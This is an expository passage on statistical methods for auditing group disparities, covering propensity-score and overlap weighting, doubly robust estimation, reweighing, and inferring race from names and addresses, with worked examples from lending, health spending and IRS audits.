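*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) illustrates this with 24 invented job applicants, 12 women and 12 men, who also differ in one binary characteristic. The employer hires five women and five men, so the raw disparity is zero.

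| Value | Women hired | Men hired | e(x) | Weight, women | Weight, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 | 1/3 | 3 | 1.5 |

After weighting, each group has 24 applicants, half with each value, as in the whole pool. The employer hires 12 of the 24 weighted women (2 × 1.5 + 3 × 3) and 9 of the 24 weighted men (1 × 3 + 4 × 1.5), an adjusted gap of 12.5 percentage points in favour of women. This gap doesn't appear in the raw figures because most of the women had the value that led to fewer hires.

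Binning gives the same answer. The gap is zero at one value and 25 points at the other, and each value has 12 applicants, so the average is again 12.5 points.

### One set of gaps, four averages

The two methods agree because the weights cancel the group sizes. If a bin holds n people and a share e of them are protected, the n · e protected people each have a weight of 1/e, so their weights add up to n. The weights of the others also add up to n. Each group's weighted approval rate is therefore an average of its bin rates, with each bin counted by its size. Weighting with individual scores does the same thing with very narrow bins.

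The table of 2,000 loan applicants has five bins of 400 people each, with gaps of 0, 0, 0, −5 and −10 points. Inverse-propensity weighting counts each bin by its share of all applicants, which gives an average gap of −3.0 points. The within-bin part of the same disparity was −5.0 points because it counted each bin by its share of protected applicants.

Li and Li put these choices into one formula. The auditor chooses a function h(x), which sets how much people with characteristics x should count, relative to how common they are in the data. The weights are then

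h(x) / e(x) for a protected person, and h(x) / (1 − e(x)) for anyone else.

The share of the protected group with characteristics x is proportional to P(x) · e(x). Multiplying by h(x)/e(x) leaves P(x) · h(x), and the other group's weights give the same result. Both groups then have the same mix of characteristics, called the target population, which depends on the choice of h. The table shows four common choices of h for the loan applicants.

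| Target population | h(x) | Weight, protected | Weight, others | Approved, protected | Approved, others | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1/e | 1/(1−e) | 57% | 60% | −3.0 points |
| The protected group's profile | e | 1 | e/(1−e) | 47% | 52% | −5.0 |
| The others' profile | 1−e | (1−e)/e | 1 | 67% | 68% | −1.0 |
| Overlap population | e(1−e) | 1−e | e | 57.7% | 60% | −2.3 |

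Each of these figures is correct for a different population. A regulator who wants to know how many approvals protected applicants are missing needs −5.0, because it describes the lender's actual protected applicants. The −1.0 describes protected applicants reweighted to have the same mix of characteristics as the other applicants, most of whom fall in bins where the lender treats both groups alike. The −3.0 covers all applicants, and the −2.3 covers people whose characteristics are common in both groups. A lender's lawyer would prefer −1.0 and a plaintiff's lawyer −5.0, so the auditor should choose the target population before seeing the results.

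Other methods also imply a target population, though less explicitly. Matching with reuse gave −5.0 because it counts each of the 40 other applicants in the top bin nine times on average, which is the value of e/(1 − e) in that bin. One-to-one matching within bins gave −1.9, which corresponds to setting h(x) to the smaller of e and 1 − e.

Even an ordinary regression makes a choice. Suppose the auditor fits a linear regression of the decision on group membership and the propensity score. In a large sample, the coefficient on group membership is

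E[D · (A − e(X))] / E[e(X)(1 − e(X))],

which is the average gap in the overlap population, or −2.3 points here. This remains true if approval rates don't follow a straight line along the score, as Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved, and When to Use*, note in their review of the method.

### Who counts as everyone

The average over everyone covers only the people in the auditor's records, who may not be all the applicants. Suppose the 2,000 files include every protected applicant but only one in ten of the others, so the lender had 11,000 applicants. Most of the missing people belong in the bottom bins, where there is no gap, so the average gap over the full pool is −1.4 points instead of −3.0. The figures for the two groups' profiles stay at −5.0 and −1.0, because sampling a group at a constant rate doesn't change the mix within it.

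The overlap figure moves the other way, from −2.3 to −4.0. When the others far outnumber the protected group, most propensity scores e are low, so 1 − e is close to 1 and e(1 − e) is close to e. The overlap population then resembles the protected group.

Health surveys often sample some groups more heavily on purpose. In *What's the Weight?*, Salerno, McCormick and colleagues (2024) studied how to compare Black and White Americans when the chance of being surveyed depends on race. Their weights divide by both the propensity score and the probability of selection, and the correct selection probability depends on how the analyst estimates the score. If the analyst estimates it from the sample without correcting for the sampling, the weights need the selection probability for all people with characteristics x, whatever their race, but if the analyst corrects the score first, they need the probability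 for people with those characteristics who are of the person's own race.

In simulations where selection depended on the characteristics but not on group membership, the existing methods the researchers tested missed the true difference by 9.2 to 9.5 percent, compared with 0.3 to 1.3 percent for their own. An auditor who receives a sample of files should therefore ask the lender how it selected them.

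### Extreme weights

Inverse weights can become very large. An applicant outside the protected group with a score of 0.9 counts as 10 people, and one with a score of 0.999 counts as 1,000. Refusing a loan to one such applicant can change the adjusted gap a lot.

The usual warning sign is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. It equals the real number if all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 if one person has nearly all the weight. In the loan example, inverse weights reduce the 1,000 other applicants to an effective 560, and overlap weights reduce them to 680. Weighting them to the protected group's profile leaves only 241, because the 40 people in the top bin then carry 36 percent of the weight. The 95 percent margins of error run from 5.1 points for the overlap population to 6.9 for the protected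 group's profile, so none of the four gaps is statistically significant.

Real data can be much worse. In *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments*, Li and Li (2018) compared medical spending among White, Asian, Black and Hispanic adults in an American survey. They estimated each person's probability of belonging to each group, mainly from health measures, and weighted people by the inverse of the probability for their own group.

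| Group | People surveyed | Effective number, inverse weights | Effective number, overlap weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,830 | 8,371 | 6,015 |
| Asian | 1,446 | 10 | 1,166 |
| Black | 4,020 | 2,549 | 2,234 |
| Hispanic | 5,150 | 2,482 | 3,756 |

Inverse weighting reduced the effective sample size of the 1,446 Asian respondents to only 10. One respondent had 32 percent of the group's total weight, so if that person had spent $10,000 more on health care, the estimated Asian average would have risen by $3,200.

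In their later comparison of only the White and Asian respondents, Li and Li estimated how much more White people spent per year.

| Weights | White minus Asian | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,764 | $225 |
| Inverse-propensity | $2,167 | $1,046 |
| White respondents' profile | $2,310 | $1,054 |
| Overlap | $1,227 | $220 |

The data don't show that the gap is larger in the whole population than in the overlap population, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the inverse-weighted estimate, $117 to $4,217, includes the overlap estimate. The inverse weights also failed to balance the two groups. After weighting, the groups still differed by nearly a full standard deviation on at least one characteristic, when the rule of thumb allows a tenth. The $2,167 is therefore a poor estimate even for its own target population.

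The Institute of Medicine's definition of a disparity requires keeping the groups' differences in income, education and insurance. When Li and Li restored those differences, the estimates became more erratic. The inverse-weighted gap changed sign, to −$933 (standard error $1,963), while the overlap-weighted gap fell only to $1,063 (standard error $238).

The simplest remedies are to drop people with extreme scores (trimming) or to cap their weights (truncation). In the four-group study, trimming removed about a fifth of the sample but only 44 of the Asian respondents. The effective number of Asian respondents rose from 10 to 695, and the White-Asian gap fell from $2,402 to $1,335, close to the overlap estimate of $1,160. But someone has to choose the cutoff, and that choice can change the conclusion. *Assessing racial disparities in healthcare expenditure using generalized propensity score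 weighting* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same survey programme. It found significant gaps between White people and each other group with truncated weights and with a version of overlap weights, but warns that plain or trimmed weights could make the differences non-significant.

### Why overlap weights are precise, and whom they neglect

Overlap weights never exceed 1, so no one person can dominate the average. They also give the most precise estimate if decisions vary equally at every score and in both groups. The gap between groups at score e, where there are n people, gets a weight proportional to n · e · (1 − e), which is then proportional to the inverse of the gap's variance.

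If the scores come from a logistic regression, overlap weights also give both groups exactly the same average for every characteristic in the regression. Fitting the regression means solving, for each characteristic x,

Σ (Aᵢ − eᵢ) · xᵢ = 0.

Moving the terms for the other group to the right-hand side gives

Σ over protected people of (1 − eᵢ) · xᵢ = Σ over others of eᵢ · xᵢ,

and these are the overlap-weighted totals. The equation for the regression's constant term makes the total weights equal as well, so the averages match.

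This balance comes from the arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that the scores are right. In the earlier example with three income levels, a faulty regression gave everyone a score of 0.5. Overlap weights based on those scores would all be 0.5 and would reproduce the spurious 12-point gap, even though the groups' average incomes match.

A more serious drawback for an audit is that overlap weights give little weight to many protected applicants. The top bin of the loan table holds 36 percent of protected applicants and has the largest gap, but it makes up only 11 percent of the overlap population. Li and Li argue that people who are similar across groups are the most useful to compare. That is reasonable for medical spending, where the extreme cases have unusual health. In lending, people with high propensity scores may be typical members of the protected group, so an auditor who uses overlap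 weights should report how many of them count for little in the average.

### Prediction sets

Gao and colleagues used overlap weights when they counted reversals, the cases where a subgroup's gap in set size had the opposite sign to the overall gap. The results described earlier came from two of the ten combinations of year and task in their census survey data. The next table adds the other eight, along with data on online biographies and on how Americans spend their time. All of these counts are for sets built with the simplest of the four methods they tried.

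| Prediction task | Groups | Reversals before | Reversals after | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, from biographies | Men and women | 20 | 2 | 83% |
| Activity, from time-use data | Men and women | 36 | 10 | 98% |
| Occupation, census survey, 2014–2018 | Men and women | 930 | 614 | 61–70% |
| Income, census survey, 2014–2018 | Racial groups | 922 | 717 | 95% |

In the census tasks, weighting reduced the number of reversals large enough to matter, by the researchers' own threshold, from 485 to one, but many small reversals remained. The other three ways of building the sets gave similar results for the biographies but left most of the reversals in the time-use data, for instance 51 of 72.

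Much of this improvement was predictable. The propensity score here is based on summaries of the model's own output, which can include its predicted probabilities and how evenly they are spread, rather than on people's education or age. The size of a prediction set depends on these probabilities, so with one threshold for everyone, two people with identical probabilities get sets of the same size. The more completely the summaries capture the probabilities, the closer the weighted overall gap comes to zero, just as a group-blind rule has no gap at equal propensity scores. When the overall gap is nearly zero, its sign is close to arbitrary, which may be why many small reversals remain and why their number rose in one year.

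The finding is still useful because it shows that the raw gaps came largely from the model being more certain about one group than the other. It leaves open why the model was more certain and whether the difference is fair.

Weighting changes only the comparison and leaves everyone's prediction set the same. To change the sets, Gao and colleagues propose a separate method, Tilted Mondrian. It builds on Mondrian calibration, an existing technique that sets a threshold for each group so that the group's sets contain the true answer at least, say, 90 percent of the time. That guarantee can hold for women overall but fail for women in one occupation. Tilted Mondrian raises or lowers the scores that the thresholds apply to for each combination of group and subgroup. It then recalculates the thresholds so that the guarantee for each group still holds.

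In the biographies, the largest gap between men and women in any occupation fell from 16.1 to 9.0 percentage points. It fell from 3.7 to 1.4 points in the census occupation task and from 3.3 to 2.4 in the income task. In the time-use data, where there was little to correct, it rose from 1.0 to 1.3. The method uses group membership openly, so it can create differences between people with the same characteristics.

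### Doubly robust estimates

Weighting relies on the propensity scores being right. An auditor could instead predict each person's decision from their characteristics, but that relies on the predictions being right. A doubly robust estimate combines the two and needs only one of them to be right. If m₁(x) is the predicted approval rate for protected people with characteristics x, the estimated rate for the protected group is the average over everyone of

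m₁(X) + A · (D − m₁(X)) / e(X).

The first term is the prediction. The second corrects it using the actual decisions about protected people, weighted by the inverse of the propensity score. The same formula with 1 − A and 1 − e(X) gives the rate for the others.

In the three-income example, the lender approves 20 percent of low-income applicants and 80 percent of the rest, so the true rate for the whole pool is 62 percent in either group. If the scores are all wrongly 0.5 but the predictions are right, the corrections average zero and the estimate is 62 percent for both groups. If the scores are right but the auditor predicts 62 percent for everyone, the corrections for the three income levels are −12.6, +7.2 and +5.4 points, which cancel, so both estimates are still 62 percent. If the scores and the predictions are both wrong in these ways, the estimates are 68 and 56 percent, and the whole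 12-point error returns.

Lu and colleagues describe a version for overlap weights. There, the scores also define the target population, so if the scores are wrong and the predictions are right, the auditor gets a correct average for a slightly different population.

### Drivers on a ridesharing platform

*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (Lambin and Palikot, 2026) uses doubly robust estimates to study BlaBlaCar, a French platform where private drivers sell seats on long trips. Passengers see each driver's name, photo and reviews before they book. The paper compares drivers with Arabic or African names or appearance to all other drivers, using listings from July 2017 to March 2019. It excludes listings with propensity scores below 0.05 or above 0.95. The table gives the gap in revenue per listing, in euros, with standard errors in brackets.

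| Driver's reviews | Overlap population | Minority drivers' profile | Second gap, relative to other drivers' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.61 (0.12) | −0.62 (0.12) | −11.6% |
| 6–15 | −0.50 (0.16) | −0.54 (0.15) | −8.2% |
| More than 15 | −0.22 (0.16) | −0.27 (0.13) | −3.3% |
| All drivers | −0.48 (0.08) | −0.49 (0.07) | −7.1% |

The two target populations give almost the same results. Only 14 percent of listings were by minority drivers, so most propensity scores were probably low, which would make the overlap population resemble the minority drivers. The choice of population changes statistical significance only for experienced drivers. Their gap is significant at the 5 percent level for the minority drivers' profile but not for the overlap population, though the estimates differ by only 5 cents.

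A 2018 railway strike provides evidence that reviews themselves narrow the gap. Drivers who happened to travel on strike days sold about 50 percent more seats, so they collected reviews faster. Among drivers with at most 15 reviews, minority drivers who had driven during the strike later earned €2.86 more per trip than minority drivers who hadn't. For other drivers, the increase was €1.78. The difference between these two effects is significant only at the 10 percent level.

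The choice of X is more questionable, because it includes the price. Lambin and Palikot estimate that, to win early reviews, new minority drivers set prices 7.2 percent below the level that would maximize their short-term profit, compared with 4.7 percent for other new drivers. A low price is therefore partly a response to discrimination. The estimates compare drivers who charge the same price, so they leave out the money that minority drivers lose by charging less, which is included-variable bias.

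### Reweighing is a different method

Machine-learning researchers use a similar word for something else. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe "reweighing", which changes the data used to train a model. It gives each person the weight

P(A=a) · P(D=d) / P(A=a, D=d),

where D is the past decision that the model will learn to predict. The top of the fraction is how common the person's combination of group and decision would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In their example of ten job applicants, employers hired four of five men and two of five women.

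| Combination | People | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Women, hired | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |

The weighted data show a hiring rate of 60 percent for both sexes, so the gap of 40 percentage points disappears. The formula equals P(A=a) / P(A=a | D=d), so it contains an inverse probability of group membership. But that probability is conditional on the decision, whereas a propensity score is conditional on the characteristics X. Reweighing ignores X and removes the whole disparity, including any part that legitimate characteristics could explain.

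A developer may want equal approval rates, although *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) notes that the weights are expected to affect a model's performance as well as its treatment of groups. The weights would be useless for an audit because they would equalize the rates for any lender, fair or unfair. In the loan data, reweighing would change approval rates of 47 and 68 percent to 57.5 percent for both groups.

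### What one average hides

An adjusted gap of −3.0 points could come from a lender who approves protected applicants 3 points less often at every score, or from one who treats them worse only in the top two bins. Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel. Suppose the gaps in the five loan bins were +12, +6, 0, −6 and −12 points. The average gap would be zero for all applicants and for the overlap population, even though the lender treated the groups equally only in the middle bin.

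Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, sum gaps between groups in a way that allows the same cancellation. They compare people with the same risk score from a model, and weight each gap by the number of people at that score and by how evenly the groups are mixed there, as overlap weights do. They point out that summing the gaps this way doesn't make the offsets ethically acceptable, and that a regulator could instead use the largest gap or the sum of their absolute values.

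Comparing two averages recovers some of the lost information. If g(x) is the gap among people with characteristics x, the average for the protected group's profile minus the average for the others' profile is

Cov(g(X), e(X)) / (p(1 − p)).

This difference has the same form as the disparity of a group-blind rule, with the gap in place of the decision. In the original loan table, it is −5.0 − (−1.0) = −4.0 points, so protected applicants fare worse, relative to the others, as scores rise. In the example where the gaps cancel, it is −4.8 − 4.8 = −9.6 points, which shows a pattern hidden by the overall average of zero. A difference of zero would not prove that the gap is constant, since the gap could rise and then fall as scores increase.

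The bins show the pattern directly, along with how few people some of the gaps are based on. If an auditor publishes the number of people and the approval rate for each group in each bin, readers can also calculate all four averages, whereas they could not recover the bin figures from an average.

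## When group membership is not recorded

Many lenders, insurers and government agencies don't record people's race, so they can't compare groups directly. They can still estimate the probability that each person belongs to the protected group and use it in place of the missing label. In a binned audit, this probability (the propensity score) instead summarizes the characteristics that the auditor wants to hold equal. When it replaces the label, the auditor chooses X for how well it predicts membership, not for whether it could justify a decision. A near-perfect proxy is therefore ideal, even though it would leave a binned audit with almost nobody to compare.

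### From a name and an address to a probability

The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to the group, according to the census, and adjusts it for where the person lives. With s for the surname and g for the area, and only two groups, the score is

e(s, g) = P(A=1 | s) · P(g | A=1) / [P(A=1 | s) · P(g | A=1) + P(A=0 | s) · P(g | A=0)].

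Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname belong to the protected group. Someone with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 of every 100,000 group members in the country and 1 of every 100,000 other people. The score is 0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 0.67. If the neighbourhood were instead home to 1 of every 100,000 group members and 4 of every 100,000 other people, the score would be 0.14.

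The formula assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that this is often implausible, since relatives with the same surname may live near each other. A common extension adds first names and makes a similar assumption.

BISG also needs a table of race by surname, which few countries or organisations have. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes replacing the table with short lists of names typical of each group, which experts can compile or a language model can generate.

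Chen and colleagues recount that an American regulator used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and that critics argued the method exaggerates disparities. According to Xin and colleagues, Colorado, in its draft rules for testing insurers, and New York, in its guidance to insurers, also contemplate inferring race this way.

### Three estimates of one disparity

The simplest approach is to assign people to groups by their scores and compare the groups' mean decisions. With a cutoff of 0.8, for example, the auditor labels everyone scoring above 0.8 as protected and everyone scoring below 0.2 as not protected, and drops the rest.

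The weighted estimator, which Chen and colleagues proposed as an alternative, keeps everyone and assigns nobody. A person with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a protected person and 0.3 of someone else:

Σ eᵢDᵢ / Σ eᵢ − Σ (1 − eᵢ)Dᵢ / Σ (1 − eᵢ).

This approach is nearly the opposite of inverse-propensity weighting, which gives a low weight to a protected person with a high score. It also has a privacy advantage. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system that uses BISG probabilities to compare groups without assigning any individual to one.

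The regression estimator fits a straight line to the decisions plotted against the scores and uses the line's slope as its estimate of the disparity. The line's height at a score of 0 estimates the mean decision for people outside the protected group, and its height at 1 estimates the mean for people in the group.

In a large sample, replacing A with e in the earlier derivation of the disparity gives

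weighted estimate = Cov(D, e) / (p(1 − p)),

which is also the formula for the disparity of a group-blind rule. The true disparity has Cov(D, A) in place of Cov(D, e). The two covariances are related by

Cov(D, A) = Cov(D, e) + E[Cov(D, A | e)],

so

true disparity − weighted estimate = E[Cov(D, A | e)] / (p(1 − p)).

At any score s, Cov(D, A | e=s) equals s(1 − s) times the gap between the groups at that score. The weighted estimator therefore misses the gaps between groups at equal scores, which are exactly what a binned audit is designed to find and cannot be measured without group labels.

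The regression estimate is

Cov(D, e) / Var(e).

It differs from the truth for another reason. Splitting Cov(D, e) by group instead of by score gives

regression estimate − true disparity = E[Cov(D, e | A)] / Var(e).

The regression is therefore right if, within each group, decisions don't change with the score. This condition fails if, for example, Black applicants in mostly Black neighbourhoods are poorer than Black applicants elsewhere and the lender considers income.

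The table shows how the estimates behave in the earlier example from Chen and colleagues, a city where the score is 0.3 in the richer neighbourhood and 0.7 in the poorer one, with 100 applicants in each. The first two lenders are also theirs, and the other two are added for comparison. Approval rates are given for other applicants first, then for protected applicants. The last four columns are in percentage points.

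| How the lender decides | Richer area | Poorer area | True disparity | Cutoff of 0.5 | Weighted | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By neighbourhood income only | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | −40 | −100 | −40 | −250 |
| Favours protected applicants over their neighbours | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | −10 | −46 | −18 | −115 |
| Favours others over their protected neighbours | 80%, 70% | 30%, 20% | −30 | −54 | −22 | −135 |
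| By group only | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | −20 | −8 | −3 | −20 |

The weighted estimate is exact for the lender who treats neighbours alike, and the regression is exact for the lender who ignores the neighbourhood. In other cases the regression gives gaps of more than 100 percentage points, which are impossible for a difference between two rates. This happens because it extends a steep line from scores of 0.3 and 0.7 to 0 and 1.

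The regression estimate is never closer to zero than the weighted one, since their ratio is

weighted / regression = Var(e) / (p(1 − p)),

which is at most 1. It reaches 1 when names and addresses reveal everyone's group, and then both estimates are correct. In the city it is only 0.16.

The weighted estimate can be wrong even if the algorithm is group-blind. If the algorithm uses inputs that the scores leave out, such as income, its decisions can still differ between groups among people with the same score. Chen and colleagues note that this problem disappears if the scores are also based on all the algorithm's inputs. The auditor would then need another dataset that records both those inputs and race.

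### Why cutoffs often exaggerate a disparity

A cutoff makes two kinds of mistake. It labels some people as protected who aren't, and it misses some people who are. The error in the protected group's estimated approval rate is

w · (d_w − d_c) − m · (d_m − d_c),

where d_c is the approval rate of the people it labels correctly. A share w of those labelled protected don't belong to the group, and their approval rate is d_w. A share m of the protected group goes unlabelled or gets the wrong label, and their approval rate is d_m. This is a rearranged version of a formula by Chen and colleagues.

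For the lender in the table who favours protected applicants, the cutoff wrongly labels the 30 others in the poorer area as protected and misses the 30 protected applicants in the richer area. The lender approves 20 percent of the first group, 80 percent of the second, and 30 percent of the protected applicants the cutoff finds. The error is 0.3 × (20 − 30) − 0.3 × (80 − 30) = −18 points, so the estimated approval rate for protected applicants is 27 percent instead of 45. The missed applicants, who are better off than those the cutoff finds, account for 15 of the 18 points.

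Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. These records include race, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the truth. They used the racial mix of each applicant's census tract as the score, because the public data omit surnames.

With cutoffs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the estimated approval rates were too low for Black and Hispanic applicants and about right for White applicants, so the estimates overstated both disparities. The cutoffs missed Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their group was less common, and these applicants had higher approval rates than those the cutoffs identified. White applicants wrongly labelled as Black or Hispanic partly offset this error, because White applicants generally had higher approval rates than their Black and Hispanic neighbours.

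The overstatement grew with the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5 to 63 percent, and those who still had a label came mainly from the most segregated tracts. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cutoff is safer, because its smaller error came from two large errors that happened to offset each other.

The weighted estimator understated the Black and Hispanic disparities, as the formula predicts when White applicants do better than their neighbours. It only slightly understated the disparity for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who tend to live in more mixed areas, while the cutoff estimate could be too high or too low.

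*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a similar result for small-business loans on the online marketplace Lendio. Weighting by BISG probabilities gave a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when researchers estimated race from images. The image-based figure is also an estimate, so it is a weaker benchmark than the reported race in the mortgage data.

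### What two separate datasets can establish

An auditor in this position has two datasets that can't be joined. One contains names, addresses and decisions, and the other, usually the census, contains names, addresses and race. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that such data generally can't determine the disparity, however large both datasets are. They recommend reporting the full range of disparities consistent with the data.

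The range can be calculated for the lender who favours protected applicants. Without labels, the auditor sees 73 approvals among the 100 applicants in the richer area and 27 among the 100 in the poorer area. The richer area has 30 protected applicants and 70 others, so at least 3 and at most 30 of its approvals went to protected applicants. In the poorer area, between 0 and 27 approvals could have gone to protected applicants. The lender therefore approved between 3 and 57 of the 100 protected applicants. The rest of its 100 approvals went to the 100 other applicants, so the disparity could be anywhere from −94 to +14 points.

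In general, if d(x) is the approval rate among people with name and address x, the width of the range is

E[min(e(x), 1 − e(x), d(x), 1 − d(x))] / (p(1 − p)).

It is zero only if names and addresses fully determine either people's group or the decisions made about them. The lender who decides by neighbourhood alone meets the second condition, so the auditor can be certain of that lender's 40-point disparity.

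Kallus and colleagues extend the method to differences in error rates and apply it to mortgage decisions and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. They show that better proxies or extra assumptions can narrow the range. They call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious", which is fair if the auditor has only the two datasets. But even a small sample of people whose race is known can rule out much of the range.

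### Race and American tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used such a sample to study the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which doesn't record taxpayers' race. They examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited around 780,000, or 0.53 percent. They used first names, surnames and addresses to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. The range that Kallus and colleagues recommend was too wide here to show even which group the IRS audited more often.

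Elzayn and colleagues used the two error formulas to narrow it. If E[Cov(D, A | e)] and E[Cov(D, e | A)] are both positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate too high, so the true disparity lies between them. If both are negative, the true disparity still lies between the estimates, but their order is reversed, as with the lender who favours others over their protected neighbours. If they have opposite signs, both estimates can err in the same direction. This happens with the lender who favours protected applicants, where the true disparity of −10 points lies outside the range from −115 to −18.

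There were reasons to expect both to be positive for tax audits. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and single parents may face more audits because of the rules for claiming children. This would produce a gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers even when their scores are equal. Black people with distinctively Black names also tend to have lower incomes, so audit rates among Black taxpayers may rise with the score.

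The researchers checked this by matching tax returns to voter registrations in North Carolina, where most voters report their race. In 1.6 million matched returns, both quantities were positive and statistically significant. When the returns were sorted by score, as in a binned audit, Black taxpayers had higher tax audit rates than others with similar scores.

The next table gives the results in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often. The Earned Income Tax Credit is a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The last column uses the race that North Carolina voters reported, weighted to resemble the national population.

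| Taxpayers | Weighted | Regression | Reported race, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.81 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Claimed the credit | 1.95 | 2.89 | 2.39 |
| Did not claim it | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Overall, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The North Carolina figures fall inside the national range in the first two rows and above it in the third, though even a weighted sample from one state may differ from the country. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence for the upper limit in the third row, because the second covariance was indistinguishable from zero.

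The gap in North Carolina was 0.84 points before weighting. A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that nearly half of that gap was between people with equal scores, which the weighted estimator alone would have missed.

The range also depends on how well the scores separate the groups. When Elzayn and colleagues used addresses without names, the range widened to between 0.70 and 1.74 points. The ratio of the lower estimate to the upper fell from 0.60 to 0.40, so addresses alone were considerably less informative.

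The selection process didn't use race, so the disparity must come from other information about taxpayers and how the IRS used it. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and claimants faced more audits, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the disparity. Racial differences in audit rates among claimants accounted for 70 to 73 percent. This share ranged from 32 to 83 percent under other ways of splitting the total, including different choices of reference group.

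The researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to find out why claimants' audit rates differed. Black claimants had higher audit rates than others who underreported similar amounts of tax. This appeared to be mainly because the IRS focused on overclaimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. Black claimants more often broke the rules for claiming children, while the claimants who owed the most were disproportionately non-Black people who hid business income.

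In simulations, an algorithm that targeted the largest total underpayments would have audited Black claimants less often than others and recovered more money. It would also have cost more to run, because auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other claimants.

*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extends the same approach to differences in error rates. In voter data, its ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods. The approach still requires knowing the race of some people, which companies can collect through voluntary surveys, as Meta has started to do.

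### When the probabilities are wrong

The formulas for the weighted and regression estimators assume calibrated scores. In North Carolina, the tax-audit scores were close to calibrated overall but somewhat too low for people who claimed the credit. Correcting them widened the national range from 0.81–1.34 to 0.77–1.62 points.

Chance errors in the name and address data also add uncertainty to the estimate. With 148 million returns, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the weighted estimate was 0.81 to 0.82 points. When Elzayn and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the probabilities, it widened to 0.73 to 0.91. A large number of decisions can therefore make an estimate look much more precise than it is.

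For error rates, the important question is whether the scores are wrong for the people whom the algorithm gets wrong. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, study algorithms that support medical decisions, including one for osteoporosis treatment. Take the false negative rate, the share of people with a disease whom the algorithm misses. If ν is this rate for all patients and ν_W is the weighted estimate for the protected group, the error in ν_W is

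[(1 − ν_W) · ν · ε − ν_W · (1 − ν) · ε′] / P(A=1 | disease).

Here ε is the average error in the scores of the patients the algorithm misses, and ε′ is the average error for those it detects. Suppose the algorithm misses 20 percent of all patients with the disease, the weighted estimate of the protected group's miss rate is 25 percent, and 30 percent of patients with the disease belong to that group. If the scores are 3 percentage points too low for missed patients and correct for the others, the error in the estimate is 0.75 × 0.20 × (−0.03) / 0.30, or −1.5 points, so the group's true miss rate is 26.5 percent.

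An auditor without labels can't measure ε or ε′. Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values and reporting the resulting range of error rates. The reported range is only as reliable as the auditor's judgment of which values are plausible.

Even fairly accurate labels can give a misleading estimate of a disparity. Xin and colleagues studied car insurance prices for 1.85 million North Carolina voters and assigned each voter the most likely race based on name and address. They estimated each voter's premium as the average for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters' when the voters were grouped by reported race, and $3.42 higher when they were grouped by assigned race.

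Labelling errors would normally make the gap smaller. About 22 percent of the voters labelled Black were White, and the method labelled about a third of Black voters as White, so each labelled group was a mixture. Xin and colleagues calculated that this mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71. But the errors also depended on where people lived, which more than reversed the reduction. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment reduced the gaps to $1.74 and $2.27, but they still differed.

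This resembles the overstatement in the mortgage data, since the Black people a cutoff identifies tend to live in mostly Black areas. Xin and colleagues didn't test the weighted estimator, which might have done better because, by construction, voters of the same age group and sex in one ZIP code had the same premium regardless of race.

Xin and colleagues also describe a correction by McCartan and co-authors (2025), which uses surnames to estimate the disparity without group labels. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to decisions among people who share the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. Under that assumption, the auditor gets a single estimate instead of a range. But the assumption could fail if surnames also reflect family wealth or national origin, and the auditor can't fully test it without knowing people's race.

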